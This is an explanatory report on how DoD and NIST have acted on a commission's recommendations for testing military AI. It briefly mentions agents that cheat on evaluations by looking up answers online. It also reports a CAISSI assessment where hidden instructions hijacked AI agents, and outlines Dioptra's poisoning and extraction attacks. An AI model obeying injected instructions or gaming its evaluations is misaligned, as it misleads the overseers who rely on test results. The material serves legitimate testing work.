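In its final report, the commission asked DoD to restructure how it writes requirements. In August 2025, DoD ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which senior officers had reviewed and approved requirements. DoD also told the officers' council to stop approving the individual services' requirements, as far as the law allowed, and to concentrate on problems that affect several services.

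DoD's main reason was speed. A faster process would help AI developers, who may learn halfway through a project that a requirement is wrong or that users need something else. But a service can approve a vague requirement quickly, which would leave testers no better off.

The commission wanted requirements that testers could check, and CNAS was still asking for something similar in 2025. CNAS recommended that programme offices talk to testers and users from the start and keep revising the performance measures with them, because a model's technical scores may not predict how useful it is in operations. It also wanted guidance on turning broad principles of responsible AI, such as "equitability", into things testers can measure. Ending the old approval process makes such revisions easier, but each service has to choose to make them.

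### The testing staff

DOT&E oversees operational tests of major systems and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It is separate from the offices that develop and buy those systems, so it has less reason to want a particular weapon to pass.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate work that was redundant or not legally required, and to lay off civilian staff, according to a June 2026 letter from GAO. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, down from 94 people. DoD had issued its manual on operational testing of AI less than six months earlier. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that DOT&E might no longer be able to oversee important programmes adequately.

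DoD also wants to spend much less through its operational testing account. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for fiscal year 2025, $336.1 million for 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for 2027. From 2026 to 2027, DoD's planned total for research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. The actual cut to operational testing may be smaller than the account suggests, since DoD could have moved some of the work to another account.

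If DOT&E was duplicating tests that the armed services already do well, a smaller office could carry out its legal duties just as effectively. Those duties include reports to Congress, so the reports should continue. Early help for a programme that has never tested an AI system is more likely to be cut, because it is easier to treat as optional. DOT&E said in its annual report that testers need expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

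In August 2025, DoD also placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary. The move may help testers, because the research and engineering office also writes the guidebooks on developmental testing, and a single under secretary can now reconcile them with the CDAO's frameworks. But the CDAO's head is now further from the top of the department and works for an official who is also responsible for developing new technology.

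Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing, assessment and monitoring. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that only three of the ten responsible AI positions DoD had authorized were filled as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO report, adds that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured.

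DoD's council for coordinating responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address its staffing needs, and DoD agreed with both.

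GAO also surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, and four said no requirements for their system matched DoD's principles for responsible AI. A Marine Corps respondent said responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses of AI that DoD had counted by February 2026, but they show that some officials could not confirm that the monitoring the commission had considered essential would take place.

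### Does testing slow AI down?

DoD justifies moving quickly by arguing that its rivals are investing heavily in military AI and that troops may suffer if they have to wait for a useful system. According to GAO, DoD's January 2026 AI strategy set new development timelines and called for an "AI first" force. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* also describes a new urgency in operational testing because of Hegseth's changes to how DoD buys weapons.

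Tests are still needed under the strategy, which directs officials to measure how new AI affects missions. An operational test is one of the best ways to do that.

In the July 2020 memo, NSCAI had argued that realistic tests early in development make deployments quicker, cheaper and more effective. Suppose a drone's navigation software fails over water. If testers find the fault in the prototype, the company's engineers can fix it before anyone depends on the drone. Otherwise, troops may discover it after DoD has delivered 1,000 drones, lose some of them and stop using the rest until the company fixes the software.

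The memo also described a faster way to approve software for security, which DoD had begun to use. Officials approve a platform's process for building and testing software, rather than each release. Automated checks run on every new version, and the approval lapses if the software's performance goes outside set limits. This approach could work for many tests of AI models, but it would not replace trials with real users and a realistic enemy.

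A long trial at the end of development delays a system, while automated tests on each version add little delay. But someone has to build the automated tests, choose the limits and notice when the results look wrong. The commissioners warned in 2020 that much of DoD's testing workforce did not yet have the technical expertise for this. Cutting redundant jobs would do no harm if DoD kept or hired people with those skills, but it made the cuts before it knew what expertise it lacked. DOT&E said in its annual report that it plans to study the remaining workforce to find out.

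## What did the commission ask of NIST, and what has NIST produced?

The commission asked NIST to supply standards, performance metrics and tools for testing AI, and to update them regularly. NIST has since published the AI Risk Management Framework, software for attacking models, several guides to evaluation, and assessments of particular models. Most of this helps an organization plan a test and report it honestly. NIST has produced far fewer agreed measurements that two testers could apply to the same military system and then compare their results. Congress had ordered the framework, the best known of these products, before the commission's final report came out.

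### The request

NSCAI wanted NIST's products to provide "qualified confidence" in AI models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. "Qualified" most likely means that the confidence comes with stated limits. For example, a detector might find 90% of trucks in open desert by daylight but not have been tested in snow. NIST was to lead the work with experts and users from industry, universities and government.

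A civilian body suits this job in some ways. NIST doesn't buy weapons, so it has no stake in whether one passes. Much military AI begins as a commercial product, and companies would rather face one measurement than a separate one for each customer. NIST had also spent two decades comparing companies' face recognition software by running it on images the companies had not seen and publishing the error rates.

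A metric is a quantity, such as the share of trucks that a detector finds. A standard is an agreed document that can specify how to measure and report that quantity, and a tool is software that measures it. Suppose a truck fills a square 10 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size two pixels too far to the right. The box and the truck overlap by 80 square pixels and together cover 120, so the overlap ratio is 80/120, or 67%. One vendor may count this box as a find because its cut-off is 50%, while another with a cut-off of 75% does not. A standard can settle which cut-off to use.

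### The risk framework and the law behind it

NIST was already working on AI testing when the commission made its request. In August 2019 it published a plan for AI standards that called for standardized testing mechanisms and robust performance metrics, according to Nextgov's *NIST Lays Out Roadmap for Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019). In a report accompanying the appropriations act for 2021, a House committee commended the plan and encouraged NIST to carry it out.

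Congress then gave NIST a legal mandate in section 5301 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. According to the summary *National Institute of Standards and Technology Activities*, the section required NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework, with standards for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, and to establish common definitions. A note in the 2021 version of the commissioners' *Key Considerations* cites the section and advises agencies to use NIST's "future risk management framework".

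There is little evidence that the commission's earlier memos prompted the law, although Congress did put some of the commission's other proposals into the same act. In the July 2020 memo, NSCAI addressed its recommendations for a testing framework and tools to DoD and did not mention NIST in them. The companion paper called for "significant work" on metrics without assigning it to NIST. Section 5301 is part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a version of which House members had introduced in March 2020. The commission's request is better described as an endorsement of work that NIST and Congress had already begun.

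NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organization chooses metrics for its most important risks, records the risks it cannot measure, and tests the system in conditions like those it will be used in. People who did not build the system should take part in the assessment.

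The framework also calls for TEVV throughout a system's life. During design, testers check assumptions about the data and the setting. During development, they validate the model. At deployment, they examine how the system works with other equipment and with its users. Once it is in use, they monitor it, track errors and recalibrate it. This is very close to the continuous testing the commission wanted. But the framework doesn't set an overlap ratio, an error rate or a level of acceptable risk, so two teams could follow it and still produce truck counts that can't be compared.

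### Dioptra and ARIA

Dioptra is free NIST software for measuring how well a model withstands attack. A tester loads a model, records its accuracy, runs an attack and measures the accuracy again. The attack may alter the inputs, poison the training data, or query the model to extract information about it. For example, a tester might find that patterned cloth on truck roofs cuts a detector's accuracy from 90% to 55%. That result covers only the attack the tester tried, and an enemy may find a more effective one.

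In May 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that shifted NIST's focus from models to their effects on people. ARIA has three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims, red teamers try to make it fail, and in field testing people use it much as they would in ordinary life. The pilot used applications built on language models. In one scenario the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a harmless way to test whether it could keep information secret. The others involved planning meals and giving travel advice.

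The pilot's most useful result for testers was a scoring method, NIST's Contextual Robustness Index. It combines judgments of the conversations with users' answers to questionnaires, and arranges the scores in a tree so that a reader can trace a poor total back to its cause. The commission had called measuring human-AI teams an unsolved problem, and field testing is a step towards solving it. Using a meal planner is very different from working in a targeting cell, so DoD would need its own scenarios and users.

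### The centre that evaluates models

NIST's AI Safety Institute dates from late 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change was partly one of wording, as the centre's description of its role now refers to "commercial SI systems" instead of "commercial AI systems".

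According to its web page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has a duty to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Its duties also include looking for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and coordinating with DoD and other agencies on methods and evaluations. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with the CDAO among its members. No joint test of a fielded military system appears to be public.

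The centre has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which NIST lists among its 2026 work. In a 2025 assessment, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models in the comparison. DoD could use such results when choosing a model, though the ratio depends on which attacks the evaluators chose.

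The centre also evaluates models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far when it argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick. But anyone can download the Chinese models the centre assessed, and the centre needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model thoroughly.

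Outside partners supply some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them, so DualChem is the kind of shared measurement the commission asked for, though it covers only chemistry.

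### The draft standard for testing

NIST's most direct attempt at a testing standard is a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it prepares with public comments and then gives to a standards organization. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines in detail what the text would contain. Its concept map puts the four terms in TEVV, which people often use interchangeably, into an order.

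| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any documented way of determining how far a system meets set criteria | All of the work below |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification | Does the detector find the share of trucks named in the contract? |
| Validation | Evaluation against the intended use | Does it help these analysts over this forest? |
| Testing | One method of evaluation, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure | Score the detector on a fixed set of images |

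Interviewing the analysts is therefore evaluation, not testing, though it may help with validation. Much of what DoD calls operational testing would count as validation. The distinction between verification and validation is useful in practice because a developer can verify a detector alone but needs to know about the users to validate it.

In its outline, NIST put specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. The main text would be a framework for choosing among them. According to the outline, the methods can give little certainty. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Many findings will be probabilities, and they go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each produce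 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations.

The outline also warns against measuring the wrong thing. An organization that wants a secure system but checks only the model will miss weaknesses in the equipment around it. Similarly, image compression made the truck detector miss eight trucks.

Commenters wanted different things from the standard. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) praised the process in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* and supported voluntary standards based on industry's expertise. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, objected that AI evaluation is wider than TEVV and includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The outline already makes evaluation the broadest term and gives interviews and surveys as examples, so the dispute may be about emphasis.

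NIST has made slow progress on the testing standard. At the end of July 2026, it still listed the standard as a draft outline, while a companion standard on documenting models and data had just reached a full public draft. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a task group in NIST's AI consortium, which NIST renamed and reorganized in May 2026, is working on the testing text. When NIST finishes, it will submit the text to the American committee that feeds into an international subcommittee on AI standards. After that, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. International standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication, so testers may not have this one before 2029.

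### Newer guidance on measurement

NIST has meanwhile issued other guidance. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments. Like an athletics competition, an assessment consists of several events, each of which produces data on something the organization wants to know. For the truck detector, one event might be a scored set of images and another a simulated night shift with real analysts. The method also covers language models and agents. The draft came more than three years after the risk framework called for TEVV, and it leaves the choice of events to the user.

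NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, Executive Gov reported. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the 100 are a random sample of the questions that officers might ask, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 72% to 88%. Another model that scores 84% on its own sample of 100 may therefore be no better.

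NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of the AI. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, p is 88%, and if they are equal it is 50%. An evaluator can then see whether a high score comes from a good model or from easy questions. The method can mislead if the evaluator chooses the wrong statistical model.

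Some of NIST's other guidance relates to problems the commission raised. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI after deployment, when drift appears. The centre has also written about agents that cheat on evaluations, for instance by finding the answer online. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for comment. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use AI, so measuring it requires a comparison with people working without AI.

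### How far agreed metrics exist

NIST has supplied a good deal of guidance on process, but agreed measures exist mainly for narrow tasks. Image specialists have long used the overlap ratio and the share of objects found, and face recognition has its error rates, but none of these measures came from the commission's request. Broader qualities such as robustness or trustworthiness have no single accepted measure. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

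A NIST programme launched in July 2026 may yield more comparable scores. It grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which makes the scores harder to game. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), but not military uses.

NIST's products are voluntary, and DoD's testers need to follow one only if DoD writes it into a policy, contract or test plan. Some of the guidance has reached them indirectly through the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which draws on NIST's risk framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* nonetheless found that DoD lacked standardized, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety. NIST could define how to count a truck in a test image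 and how to keep the images away from vendors, but DoD would have to provide the images, many of them classified, and set the pass mark.
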